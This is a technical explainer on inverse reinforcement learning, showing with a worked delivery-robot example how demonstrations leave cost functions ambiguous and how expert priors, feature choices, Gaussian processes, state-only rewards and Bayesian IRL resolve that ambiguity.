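# Using human domain knowledge as a prior or regulariser when learning reward and cost functions from demonstrations

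## What demonstrations leave undecided about a cost function

Delivery robots, route planners and self-driving cars commonly choose what to do by adding up scores. A reward function gives each state or action a number, with higher numbers being better. A cost function is a reward function with the sign reversed, so lower is better. Engineers often struggle to write a function that reliably produces the right behaviour, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers the function from demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and actions by someone doing the task. Arora and Doshi (2018) define IRL as modelling another agent's preferences from its observed behaviour.

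Demonstrations rarely determine the cost function, because many functions explain the same behaviour. Some of these would send a robot down the first flight of stairs it encountered. People usually know something relevant in advance, such as that stairs are dangerous, that most places carry no special cost, or that cost falls as the goal gets nearer. An engineer can build that knowledge into the learning as a prior belief, a penalty, a starting point or a rule. What the demonstrations leave undecided determines how much the learner must rely on this knowledge.

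A system could also copy the behaviour directly, without learning a reward. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, distinguish between learning how an expert solves a task and learning why the expert acts that way. Learning the reward is worthwhile mainly when conditions change, because a planner can use it to work out new behaviour where nobody has given a demonstration. Reward learning also works at scale. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite a route-preference function with 360 million parameters that Google Maps researchers learned from 110 million trips, which improved route quality by 16–24%.

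### The task and the person doing it

Most of this research models a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has states (for a robot, the cell it stands in), actions (the moves open to it), and transition probabilities (the chance of each next state after each action). It also has a reward and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random, and an optimal policy maximises the expected total of discounted rewards. The optimal action value Q(s, a) is the expected total from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on.

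To infer a reward from behaviour, a learner needs a behaviour model, which is an assumption about how the demonstrator's reward relates to the recorded actions. The simplest assumption is that people act optimally, but then a single mistake rules out the true reward. Two common models allow for such mistakes.

One model of the demonstrator is a softmax over the optimal action values Q(s, a). In state s, the person picks action a with probability proportional to exp(β Q(s, a)), where β sets how consistent the person is. The choices are nearly random when β is near zero and nearly optimal when β is large.

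The other is the maximum-entropy model from *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), which assigns probabilities to whole paths. When each action has only one possible outcome, a path's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Ziebart and colleagues derived this by choosing, from all path distributions whose average features (such as miles of motorway or number of left turns) match the demonstrations, the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that commits to no further preference.

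The maximum-entropy model and the action softmax can disagree even when every path is equally good. Suppose three routes from A to B have the same total reward. Routes 1 and 2 share a road before splitting, while route 3 has its own road from the start. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of 1/3. The action softmax gives 1/2 to each of the two roads out of A, so route 3 gets 1/2 and the other routes get 1/4 each. The models differ because the action softmax values the shared road by the maximum over later options. A "soft" action value replaces that maximum with the logarithm of the options' summed exponentials. This adds log 2 to the value of the shared road, which leads to two equal routes, and raises its probability from 1/2 to 2/3. For tasks with random outcomes, a variant called maximum causal entropy uses these soft values throughout. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal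 Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) called it the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

Ziebart and colleagues fitted the maximum-entropy model and the action softmax to GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers and tested them on 7,403 other trips. The maximum-entropy model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, only slightly more than the 77.3% for the action softmax, and a plain fastest-route rule scored 72.4%. The two models differed more in the average log probability they gave the drivers' routes, −6.85 against −7.91, which makes a typical route nearly three times as probable under the maximum-entropy model. These probabilities matter more than route overlap for a learner that will weigh demonstrations against prior beliefs.

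Skalse and colleagues remark that human demonstrations are rarely optimal or softmax-distributed, so IRL methods are often misspecified, meaning that they assume something false about the demonstrator. Rawat and Rust contrast two interpretations of the softmax model's randomness. A worse-looking choice may be an error or, in the interpretation economists prefer, the person may have seen something that the analyst did not.

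### A delivery robot and ten choices

A small example makes the gaps visible. A delivery robot scores each route by

cost = length + w_G × (number of grass cells) + w_S × (number of stair cells).

The features are length, grass cells and stair cells. The length weight is 1 by assumption, and the weights to learn are w_G for grass and w_S for stairs. Each trip ends at the destination, and there is no discounting.

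In ten demonstrations, people chose between a pavement route of length 10 and a grass shortcut of length 6 that crosses 4 grass cells. They took the pavement 9 times. The pavement costs 10 and the shortcut costs 6 + 4w_G. With two routes and a single fork, the two behaviour models coincide (taking β = 1), and both give

P(pavement) = exp(−10) / [exp(−10) + exp(−(6 + 4w_G))] = sigmoid(4w_G − 4),

where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). The log likelihood of the ten choices is therefore

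9 log sigmoid(4w_G − 4) + log sigmoid(4 − 4w_G).

The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to w_G is 36 − 40 P(pavement), which is zero when P(pavement) = 0.9. That requires 4w_G − 4 = log 9 ≈ 2.197, so the maximum-likelihood value is w_G = 1.55. At this value, a grass cell bothers people about as much as an extra 1.55 units of walking.

Ten choices give only a rough estimate of w_G. Any value between about 1.25 and 2 has a log likelihood within one unit of the maximum. More walks across the same site would narrow that range, but they would not help estimate w_S, which does not appear in the formula.

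### Functions that fit equally well

The set of reward functions that explain the observed behaviour is usually called the feasible set, the name used in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025). Its size was the main concern from early on. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) called the problem degeneracy. The most degenerate member of the set is a constant reward. For example, if every state has zero reward, every policy is optimal, including the demonstrator's.

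A noisy behaviour model gets rid of that solution. If all the robot's costs were zero, including the cost of length, people would choose pavement or grass with equal probability under the model. The recorded choices are about 40 times more probable at w_G = 1.55 than with all costs at zero. Assuming a model of how people err therefore removes part of the ambiguity.

Multiplying every reward by 3 leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so demonstrations from a perfect optimiser carry no information about the scale of the rewards. Under the softmax model, demonstrations give information only about the product of that scale and β, because tripling the rewards has the same effect on choice probabilities as tripling β, the person's consistency. The value w_G = 1.55 therefore depends on the assumption that β is 1. If β were 3, the same nine-to-one record would give w_G = 1.18. Suppose the robot then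 reaches a site where it can take either a shortcut of length 4 that crosses 4 grass cells or the usual pavement of length 10. At w_G = 1.55 the shortcut costs 10.2, so the robot stays on the pavement. At w_G = 1.18 the shortcut costs 8.7, so the robot cuts across the grass. Both values fit the demonstrations equally well, so the robot's route depends on which β was assumed.

Potential shaping is the most general of the classic ambiguities. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, with zero at states where the task ends, and replace the reward R by

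R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next state. Along any path the added terms cancel in sequence: each step adds γ times the potential of the state it enters, and the next step, discounted by one more factor of γ, subtracts the same amount. Only −Φ at the starting state survives. Every path from a given start gains or loses the same amount, so their ranking stays put. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this kind of change preserves the optimal policy, as does positive rescaling, and that any other change may produce a worse policy unless one assumes more about the MDP.

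For the robot, let Φ be −3 in a courtyard that the grass shortcut crosses and zero everywhere else. Entering the courtyard now costs 3 more and leaving it costs 3 less. Route totals don't change, so no demonstration of a trip through the courtyard could contradict the new function. But to an engineer looking at the learned cost map, the courtyard would look like a place the robot should avoid. This makes it hard to check a learned cost against what experts know, because the numbers on individual cells can be wrong without affecting behaviour.

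Adding the same constant to every reward is the special case where Φ is constant, as long as the task never ends. It is no longer harmless when trips end, because shorter trips then include the constant fewer times. For example, charging an extra 1 per unit of length raises the robot's pavement cost to 20 and its shortcut cost to 12 + 4w_G, which moves the grass weight at which people should be indifferent from 1 to 2.

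Rawat and Rust show that, under the softmax, the log ratio of two action probabilities in a state gives the difference between the two action values but does not determine their common level. A grid of 100 cells with 4 actions each has 400 rewards to learn, one for each cell and action, while a policy on it contains only 300 independent probabilities. This leaves one number per state undetermined, which is exactly what a potential function contains. Economists who estimate such models often supply this number by assuming that they know the reward of one action in every state, for example that doing nothing is worth zero. Rawat and Rust call this assumption "far from innocuous" because, when it is false, the model can still fit the observed behaviour perfectly while predicting the wrong behaviour under new conditions.

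### Ambiguity that matters after a change of scene

Skalse and colleagues point out that a learner needs to distinguish two reward functions only if they lead to different results in the intended use. If the robot will only ever plan routes at the demonstration site, with the same start and the same door, the cost assigned to the courtyard makes no practical difference. An engineer therefore has to ask which differences within the feasible set would change the robot's behaviour in the places where it will be used.

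Multiplying the whole cost function by a positive constant leaves the best route unchanged on any map. Potential shaping also leaves it unchanged, provided that the learned function scores the full transition from one state to the next and that the task ends in the same places. For example, shaping might add 3 to a route's cost when the robot enters a courtyard and subtract 3 when it leaves. If some deliveries end inside the courtyard, the 3 is never subtracted, so a planner choosing between a drop-off point inside and one outside would wrongly avoid the courtyard.

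Demonstrations leave more undecided when outcomes are random. Many learned functions score only a state and an action, with the shaping term averaged over next states using their probabilities in training. Suppose an action led with equal chance to a state of potential 0 or a state of potential 10. Ignoring discounting, the averaged term adds 5. At a new site where the second outcome has only a 10% chance, the correct addition would be 1, but the learned function still adds 5 and so overvalues the action by 4. Rawat and Rust state the general result that reward functions that produce identical behaviour under one set of transition probabilities can produce different behaviour under another.

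Even a cost function defined on the full transition can be wrong in a new environment, because behaviour depends only on the function's average over next states. If a ramp is wet half the time, a constant cost of 2 explains the same choices as a cost of 4 when wet and 0 when dry. Where the ramp is wet only one time in ten, the expected costs are 2 and 0.4. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the transition probabilities differ between the training and deployment environments, a reward function that fits the training behaviour perfectly can take any expected value in deployment. The theorem relies on rewards that may depend on the next state, so a designer who can use domain knowledge to rule out that dependence avoids this form of the problem.

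Experimental evidence suggests that the difference can be large. Rawat and Rust recount work by Fu and colleagues (2018) with a simulated four-legged "ant" that lost the use of two legs at test time. An ant trained by generative adversarial imitation learning, whose training signal comes from a classifier that separates expert behaviour from the learner's, failed completely. Fu and colleagues' own method learned the shaping potential as a separate term and kept only the remainder as the reward. With that reward, the ant developed a new crawling gait. The proof behind the method assumes deterministic transitions and a reward that depends only on the state. The second assumption is prior knowledge about the task that data from one environment would not have supplied.

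The robot's stairs are a cruder case, and probably the most common in practice. No demonstrated choice offered a stair cell, so the likelihood is flat in w_S, and a weight of 0, 5 or −20 fits the ten choices equally well. At a new site the robot can choose between the pavement of length 10 and a shortcut of length 4 with 3 stair cells. The shortcut costs 4 + 3w_S, which is less than the pavement's 10 whenever w_S is below 2. A learner that leaves unseen weights at zero would give the shortcut a cost of 4 and send the robot down the stairs, and the mistake could not be detected from the demonstrations.

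In Skalse and colleagues' analysis, demonstrations do not constrain the reward of unreachable transitions at all, and no amount of data from the same environment changes this. They add that when the reachable states differ greatly between training and deployment, the learned reward will depend mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, meaning its built-in preference for some functions over others. The stair weight will therefore depend on an assumption, which may as well be chosen deliberately.

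The other remedy is better data. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that when demonstrators have entropy-regularised (softmax-like) behaviour, demonstrations of the same reward under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determine that reward up to a constant. If people can demonstrate at a site with stairs, a few walks there are more informative than any number of repeats at the old site. Often they can't, or the thing to avoid is too dangerous for anyone to demonstrate a preference about.

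### Where prior knowledge enters

Bayes' rule gives the simplest account of how to combine demonstrations with prior knowledge. Write w for the weights and D for the demonstrations. Then

log posterior(w | D) = log likelihood(D | w) + log prior(w) + constant.

The prior is the probability distribution over reward functions before seeing the demonstrations, and the posterior is the distribution afterwards. The log posterior is the log likelihood plus the log prior, plus a constant that does not depend on the weights w. Both the likelihood and the prior affect the posterior on the grass weight, and with enough data the likelihood dominates. The likelihood is the same for every value of the stair weight w_S, so if the prior treats the two weights as independent, the posterior on w_S is the same as the prior on w_S.

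A method can contain an implicit prior even when its formula has no prior term. Ng and Russell broke ties in the feasible set by choosing the reward that most clearly separates the observed policy from its alternatives. Rawat and Rust report that Ramachandran and Amir later showed this rule gives the MAP estimate, the single reward function with the highest posterior density, under a Laplacian prior. This prior favours rewards that are mostly close to zero, which may be a sensible belief about many tasks but is wrong for stairs.

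Prior knowledge can enter in four ways. A full Bayesian prior produces a posterior distribution, which shows the robot's designer that w_S is still uncertain, and strong enough evidence can overturn any belief that the prior does not rule out completely. A penalty, or regulariser, is a term in the training loss that grows as the function becomes less plausible. Minimising it together with the negative log likelihood gives the MAP estimate for a prior proportional to exp(−penalty), when such a prior exists, but training returns a single function with no measure of uncertainty. An initialisation sets only the starting values for training, for instance those of an existing cost map, and adds nothing to the objective. Gradient training on the ten choices would move the grass weight from any reasonable start towards 1.55, but the gradient for w_S is zero, so the stair weight stays where the engineer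 put it. A hard constraint, such as w_S ≥ 2 or a ban on stair cells, removes functions or routes from consideration, and no later demonstration can restore them.

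## Sorting what the expert knows and choosing the features

Experts describe a task in ordinary statements, and most statements suit one device better than the others. The table matches each kind of statement to a device, with examples for the delivery robot. The last column shows whether later demonstrations can override what the expert said.

| What the expert knows | Example | Device | Can demonstrations overrule it? |
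|---|---|---|---|
| The sign or rough size of a weight | "Avoiding a stair cell is worth a detour of about 5" | Prior on that weight | Yes, unless the prior rules out the true value |
| Few states matter | "Most of the site is ordinary ground" | Sparse prior, which favours rewards at or near zero | Yes |
| Neighbouring states are alike | "If one patch is muddy, so is the patch beside it" | Correlated prior or kernel | Yes |
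| Progress is steady | "Each step towards the door should help a little" | Penalty on abrupt changes in cost along a path | Yes |
| A variable is irrelevant | "The colour of the paving makes no difference" | Omission or masking of the feature | No |
| Something must never happen | "Never enter the loading bay" | Hard constraint | No |
| An existing cost function mostly works | "The old planner is fine except near the school" | Initialisation, or a residual reward (a learned correction added to the old function) | Yes, where demonstrations exist |

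Some statements could go in more than one row. "Stairs are dangerous" might mean a large weight or a ban. An engineer can find out which by asking how long a detour the expert would accept to avoid one stair cell. An answer of 5 gives the centre of a prior on w_S, while an expert who would accept any detour is describing a constraint. When the expert calls a variable irrelevant, the engineer can omit it if it never matters, or keep it and mask it in some tasks if it matters in others. *Masked IRL* (2025) gets such masks from a language model.

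A prior on the stair weight is useless if the cost function has no stair feature. The engineer therefore has to choose the features and the form of the function that combines them before using most of the other methods.

### The feature list as a prior

The robot's cost is a weighted sum of length, grass cells and stair cells. Any property missing from that list has a weight of zero that no number of demonstrations can change. In Bayesian terms, the engineer has given probability one to a zero weight. Enough walks past a staircase will override even a strong prior on the stair weight w_S. But if people avoid a noisy road and the list has no noise feature, the robot can't learn to avoid noise, and it may attribute the detours to something else.

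A more flexible function doesn't remove this limit. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) describe a finite feature list as a truncation of the infinite collection of basis functions that could express any reward, and point out that this restricts which rewards can be learned whether a weighted sum or a neural network combines the features. A network that receives only length, grass and stairs must give the same cost to any two routes that match on all three.

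The weighted sum also assumes that each feature contributes separately. Suppose each grass cell adds 0 to the cost people assign a route on dry days and 3 on wet days. The pavement still costs 10, and the shortcut has length 6 and 4 grass cells. People will nearly always take the shortcut when it is dry (6 against 10) and the pavement when it is wet (10 against 18). Fitting a single grass weight to equal numbers of wet and dry days gives a w_G of about 1, which makes both routes cost about 10. The learned function therefore predicts almost no preference on any day, although people have a strong preference every day. Adding a feature for rain doesn't help, because it adds the same amount to both routes, but adding a count of wet grass cells does. A linear cost can therefore represent an interaction if someone includes that interaction as a feature.

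Engineers accept these restrictions because learning from a short list of features takes little data. Without such a list, the learner has to work out both which features matter and how much from the same demonstrations. Bobu and colleagues give the example of a person who shows a robot arm how to carry a cup around a laptop. From one demonstration, the robot could just as easily infer that the person wants the cup upright or likes curved paths.

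The same choice arises when the demonstrations are text. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) learns a reward for a language model from expert responses, using a fixed feature map chosen by a practitioner. A classifier learns to use those features to separate the experts' responses from the model's own. The reward is the logarithm of the classifier's score, so two responses with the same features get the same reward even if they read very differently.

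### Similar features, similar rewards: Gaussian processes

An expert may know which measurements could matter without knowing how they combine. A Gaussian process suits this case. It is a probability distribution over functions, in which the values at any finite set of points have a joint normal distribution. *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011) uses one as a prior over rewards.

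The engineer's belief about similarity goes into the kernel, a formula for the covariance between the rewards of two states with features x and x′:

k(x, x′) = b exp(−½ Σ λ_i (x_i − x′_i)²).

The number b sets the overall variance, and λ_i is the relevance weight of feature i. Suppose the robot describes each cell by its distance to the nearest stairs and to the nearest bench, with relevance weights of 1 and 0. If two cells differ by 1 in their distance to stairs, their rewards have a correlation of exp(−0.5) = 0.61, and if they differ by 3, the correlation is 0.01. Distance to a bench has no effect, so two cells equally far from stairs must have the same reward, even on opposite sides of the site.

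Leaving aside some numerical safeguards, training goes as follows.

1. Choose a set of states, called inducing points, whose rewards u the learner will estimate directly. Levine and colleagues took every state in the demonstrations and added random ones.
2. Compute the rewards r of all other states from u as K_ru K_uu⁻¹ u, where the matrices K hold the kernel values. With a single inducing point of reward −5, a cell that differs by 1 in distance to stairs gets −3.0, and a cell that differs by 3 gets −0.06.
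3. Compute the log likelihood of the demonstrations under r, using the maximum-entropy model.
4. Add the log prior of u, which is −½ uᵀK_uu⁻¹u − ½ log|K_uu| plus a constant, and subtract a penalty Σ log(λ_i + 1) on the relevance weights.
5. Adjust u, b and the λ_i together to maximise the total.

In the fourth step, the method learns which features are relevant. The term −½ uᵀK_uu⁻¹u is strongly negative when two points have different rewards but the kernel treats them as nearly identical. If the demonstrations require different rewards for cells that differ only in distance to stairs, raising that feature's λ makes the term less negative. When a feature explains nothing, the penalty pulls its λ towards zero.

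This prior doesn't solve the problem of the unseen stairs. If the demonstration site has no stairs, the data give no reason to raise the relevance weight of a stair feature. With a weight of zero, a stair cell gets the same reward as otherwise identical ordinary ground. With a large weight, its reward falls back to the prior mean of zero, though the Gaussian process would at least give it a high variance. Levine and colleagues used only the predicted mean, but suggested that the variance could support a cautious policy or show where the expert should give more demonstrations.

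Their main test was a 32 × 32 grid with coloured objects scattered over it. The true reward was negative within 3 cells of colour 1, positive if the cell was also within 2 cells of colour 2, and zero everywhere else. A linear function can't represent this reward because it adds a separate contribution for each colour. If being near colour 1 alone is bad and being near colour 2 alone is neutral, the sum makes being near both bad.

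Levine and colleagues compared their Gaussian process method with linear maximum-entropy IRL, with and without a sparse Laplace prior, and with an earlier algorithm of theirs that constructs features but assumes an optimal expert. They measured how much true reward each learned function lost, on the training grid and on four new grids. With 16 or more demonstrations of 8 steps, the Gaussian process did as well as the true reward. It still did so with 12 colours, most of them distractors. The Laplace prior helped the linear method but couldn't make up for the limits of a linear reward.

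A test on a simulated motorway showed more clearly that a good training score can hide reliance on the wrong features. The demonstrated driver went as fast as possible but stayed at or below twice the speed of traffic when within two car-lengths of a police vehicle. With discrete features, the Gaussian process was only modestly better than the other methods on the training road but much better on new roads, because the others had fitted the behaviour using the wrong features. Levine and colleagues also ran the test with demonstrations from human drivers, and the Gaussian process again came closest to the intended policy.

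They say they chose these tasks to be hard for linear methods. They expect plain maximum-entropy IRL to do about as well as the Gaussian process when an engineer already has features whose weighted sum gives the reward. The Gaussian process objective can also have several local maxima, and they needed random restarts to find a good one for a version of the kernel designed for abrupt changes in reward.

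### A reward that depends only on the state

Another kind of structural knowledge concerns the function's inputs. An expert may believe that a robot's location matters but the action it takes there doesn't. An engineer can build this in by giving the reward function only the current state as input. This restriction is useful because a function of the current state alone generally can't contain a potential-shaping term, which also depends on the next state.

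Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this restriction to train the ant that learned to crawl after losing the use of two legs. They learned two functions together:

f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The engineer keeps g as the reward. The shaping term h is meant to capture the long-run value of each state. The learner needs this value to explain the expert's choices, but the value depends on the training environment.

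Training alternates between a policy π and a classifier. The classifier estimates the probability that an observed transition came from the expert,

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)),

and the policy then trains on the reward log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a|s). At the optimum the policy matches the expert and D is ½ everywhere, so f equals the log probability of the expert's action. For an expert who follows the soft-value model, this log probability is the advantage Q(s, a) − V(s), where V is the soft value of the state. If each action has only one possible outcome, the advantage is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s). That has the same form as f, with r in the place of g and V in the place of h.

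The match in form doesn't yet prove that g equals r. Setting the two expressions equal and rearranging gives

g(s) − h(s) − r(s) + V(s) = γ [V(s′) − h(s′)].

The left side depends only on s, so V − h must be the same at every state that can follow s. If these sets of possible next states overlap enough to connect the whole task, V − h is constant, and g equals the true reward up to a constant. Fu and colleagues call this overlap requirement the decomposability condition.

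A robot on a grid that must move to an adjacent cell at every step fails it. If the grid is coloured like a chessboard, white cells lead only to black ones and black cells only to white ones, so no cell can lead to both colours. With γ = 0.9, the learned reward could therefore be 0.9 too high on every white cell and 1 too low on every black one without changing the robot's behaviour. If the robot can stand still at a new site, this error will give it a false reason to wait on white cells. Allowing it to stand still during training removes the problem.

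The recovery proof therefore assumes that the true reward depends only on the state, moves are deterministic, the states are connected, and training reaches the optimum. Even then, the leftover constant can matter in tasks that end. Conversely, Fu and colleagues prove that if the true reward depends only on the state, any learned reward that gives the right behaviour under all dynamics must also depend only on the state.

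In random MDPs with 16 states, the state-only version recovered the true reward, which still gave optimal behaviour after Fu and colleagues changed the transition probabilities. A version whose reward also depended on the action did only slightly better than random. In a maze whose wall moved between training and testing, the state-only version was the only one to reach the goal consistently. The others learned to prefer the old path, which the wall now blocked.

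On the disabled ant, the state-only reward gave an average score of 130.3 over five runs. Training on the true reward gave 315.5, more than twice as much, while transferring an imitation policy directly gave −58.8. An earlier adversarial method that scores whole trajectories got −43.4 even with a state-only reward, which suggests that restricting the reward to states helps only if the method can learn the original task.

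Restricting the reward to states can also lower performance. On a simulated running robot called Half-Cheetah, with no change between training and testing, the state-only version scored 891.9, compared with 1,839.8 for the unrestricted one. The gap was much smaller on the other three benchmarks.

If the reward depends on a variable outside the physical state, an engineer may be able to add that variable to the state. For robots that switch between sub-skills, *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds the current sub-skill to the state. The guarantee still holds under the same conditions.

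### Asking people for missing features

An engineer may not know which features to list, but the person using the robot may be able to supply them. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) introduced the feature trace as a way to do this. To teach "distance from the laptop", a person moves the robot arm from directly above the laptop to a comfortable distance away. The trace gives only an ordering, in which the feature is stronger at each point than at every later point, so the person never has to put a number on any state.

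A neural network φ learns the feature from these comparisons. For an earlier state s and a later state s′, training raises

P(s above s′) = exp φ(s) / (exp φ(s) + exp φ(s′)).

A second term in the loss pushes the starting points of all traces towards one value and their end points towards another. A trace of 31 states, about the average length in the experiments, contains 465 ordered pairs, so a few traces provide many pairs for training.

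The robot must also detect when a feature is missing, which it does by checking whether its current features can explain a correction. Suppose it knows only the cup's height above the table, and someone pushes the cup sideways, away from the laptop. A much weaker push would have produced the same change in height. The more the actual push exceeds that weaker one, the less confidence the robot has in its features, and if its confidence falls below a threshold, it asks for traces.

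In the 2022 extension, Bobu and colleagues tested the approach on a seven-jointed arm. An expert needed only four traces to teach simple features well, such as height above the table. They then removed one relevant feature from the robot's list and compared their method with a neural network that learned the reward from demonstrations, raw positions and the remaining features. The network received more data points, but the reward learned with the taught feature was closer to the true one at every amount of data. The advantage also held when the robot started with no features and an expert taught it two or three, although the network caught up when only height above the table mattered.

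Results with novices were mixed. Twelve volunteers, all with a technical background, gave ten traces per feature by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse. Their features had far lower error than untrained ones. When a single feature was missing, using the volunteers' version beat the neural network, even though the network had an expert's demonstrations from the physical robot. When all the features came from novices, the advantage disappeared. The evidence is therefore stronger for letting users repair a feature list than for letting them build one. The mouse interface may partly explain the mixed results, since several volunteers complained about it.

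Sometimes the feature is on the list but the demonstrations don't show how much it matters. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes people who carry a mug past a laptop at widely varying distances. The people may not care about the laptop, or they may have been concentrating on keeping the mug upright. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own consistency parameter β_i, which multiplies the feature's weight in the behaviour model, so when β_i is near zero, any weight fits the demonstrations.

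Their method measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations and compares this with simulations in which the demonstrator attends to the feature or ignores it. The robot then names the features that people probably neglected and asks for new demonstrations with those in mind. This wouldn't find the delivery robot's missing stair weight, because the stair count was zero in every demonstration and the method treats low variation as a sign that the demonstrator attended to the feature.

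In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, participants gave extra demonstrations after a bare request, after watching the robot's current behaviour, or after hearing which feature was unclear. Naming the feature raised the normalised reward by 0.021, while the bare request lowered it by 0.018 and watching the robot lowered it by 0.016. The difference is statistically clear but small on a scale from 0 to 1. The robot always named the right feature, so the study measured only the value of a correct question. Separate simulations tested whether the robot could detect the unclear feature, and it did well. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) builds on this detection idea with preference queries and, like Merker and colleagues, assumes that a list of candidate features already exists.

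People can also correct the list of features in words. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, a system in which a language model turns a typed complaint into edits to the list. After "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", it can add distance to the laptop as a feature, widen that feature to cover all electronics, and remove an irrelevant feature for a nearby bowl. The system then learns the feature weights from demonstrations.

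In seven grid-world tests, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00, where 1 is optimal behaviour. A method that could only add features scored 1.00 when one was missing but 0.59 when an existing feature was too narrow. A method that started from an exhaustive list and could only remove features scored as low as 0.43. Over five successive corrections to a simulated robot arm, the other methods got worse as irrelevant features accumulated. FLEX uses corrections only to decide which features matter, so a correction such as "stay even further away" does not directly change a feature's weight. It also relies on the language model's common sense, which is unreliable for unusual personal preferences.

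Twelve people who tried FLEX rated it better than both single-edit methods at capturing their intent. The experimenters had chosen the preference that these people were correcting towards, and Bobu and colleagues had also told their volunteers which features to teach. Neither study tested whether people can identify a feature they care about but have never put into words.

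## Writing expert beliefs as a prior over reward functions

With stair cells on its feature list, the robot can learn that stairs matter, but until someone demonstrates near stairs it has no idea how much. A prior over reward functions supplies that belief. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the demonstrator's reward function R as a draw from a known distribution P(R), and each recorded action as evidence about the result of that draw. They assume the action softmax and a person whose policy doesn't change over time. The likelihood of the recorded pairs (s_i, a_i) is then a product over the individual choices,

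P(D | R) = Π_i exp(β Q*(s_i, a_i; R)) / Σ_a exp(β Q*(s_i, a; R)),

where Q* is the optimal action value under R. Multiplying the likelihood by P(R) gives the posterior P(R | D), up to a constant factor. Recent work such as *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still sets up the problem this way.

Ramachandran and Amir fold the denominator into a constant, although it changes with R. Adding 1 to the reward of every state raises every Q* by 1/(1 − γ) but doesn't change the expert's choices, so it shouldn't change the likelihood. Without the denominator, the likelihood would rise, and the learner would favour high rewards everywhere. *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2011) gives the full formula, as above.

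### One weight with evidence and one without

Suppose the site manager thinks that avoiding a grass cell is worth about 3 extra units of walking, and would be surprised by a figure below 2 or above 4. A normal prior on w_G with mean 3 and standard deviation 0.5 expresses this, since it puts about 95% of its probability between 2 and 4. The ten recorded choices on their own gave 1.55. Up to a constant, the log posterior is

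9 log sigmoid(4w_G − 4) + log sigmoid(4 − 4w_G) − (w_G − 3)² / (2 × 0.5²).

Its slope is 36 − 40 P(pavement) − 4(w_G − 3), which is zero at w_G ≈ 2.11, where the downward pull of the demonstrations balances the upward pull of the prior. This MAP estimate lies between the manager's figure of 3 and 1.55, the value that fits the data best. The model now predicts the pavement 98.9% of the time, which puts the chance of at least one grass shortcut in ten trips at about 11%, so the single shortcut in the demonstrations is mildly surprising. Further walks would weaken the manager's influence.

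The posterior standard deviation is about 0.40, down from 0.5 in the prior, so the robot learned only a little from the ten choices beyond what the manager had already told it. The posterior mean is 2.21, slightly above the MAP estimate, because the distribution has a longer tail on the high side.

The demonstrations provide no information about the stair weight w_S, so an independent prior on it passes unchanged into the posterior. At the new site, the pavement costs 10 and the shortcut costs 4 + 3w_S. With a normal prior centred on zero, the robot takes the stairs whether it plans with the posterior mean or the MAP estimate, because the shortcut's estimated cost is 4. With a normal prior centred on 5, the estimated cost is 19 and the robot stays on the pavement. If that prior has a standard deviation of 1, the probability that the stairs are the better route is about 0.1%.

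For stairs, a zero-centred prior is a stronger assumption than it may look, because it implies that a stair cell is as likely to please people as to bother them. Widening the prior doesn't help a planner that uses only the mean. With a standard deviation of 5, the posterior probability that w_S is above 2 is 34%, and the robot still takes the stairs.

### Computing the posterior

An engineer can plot the posterior when there are only one or two weights, but nobody can calculate its mean directly when every state has a separate reward. Ramachandran and Amir therefore estimate the mean by sampling. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, takes a random walk through the possible reward vectors.

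1. Start at a random reward vector on a grid of spacing δ and compute its optimal policy.
2. Propose a neighbouring vector on the grid.
3. Compute the current policy's action values under the proposed rewards. For a fixed policy these are linear in the rewards, so the step is fairly cheap.
4. If some other action now beats the policy's own choice in any state, update the policy. A few rounds of policy iteration, which switches each state to its best action and re-evaluates, are usually enough.
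5. Move to the proposed vector with probability min(1, P(new | D) / P(old | D)), and otherwise stay put.

The ratio in the last step cancels the posterior's normalising constant, which would be hard to compute. In the long run the walk visits each vector in proportion to its posterior probability, so the average of the visited vectors estimates the posterior mean.

Ramachandran and Amir tested this on random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states, using two imperfect simulated experts. One had stopped learning shortly before it became optimal, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. PolicyWalk came closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's algorithm, and its policies lost less value. They drew the true rewards from a Gaussian but gave PolicyWalk a uniform prior, so knowledge of the right prior can't explain the improvement.

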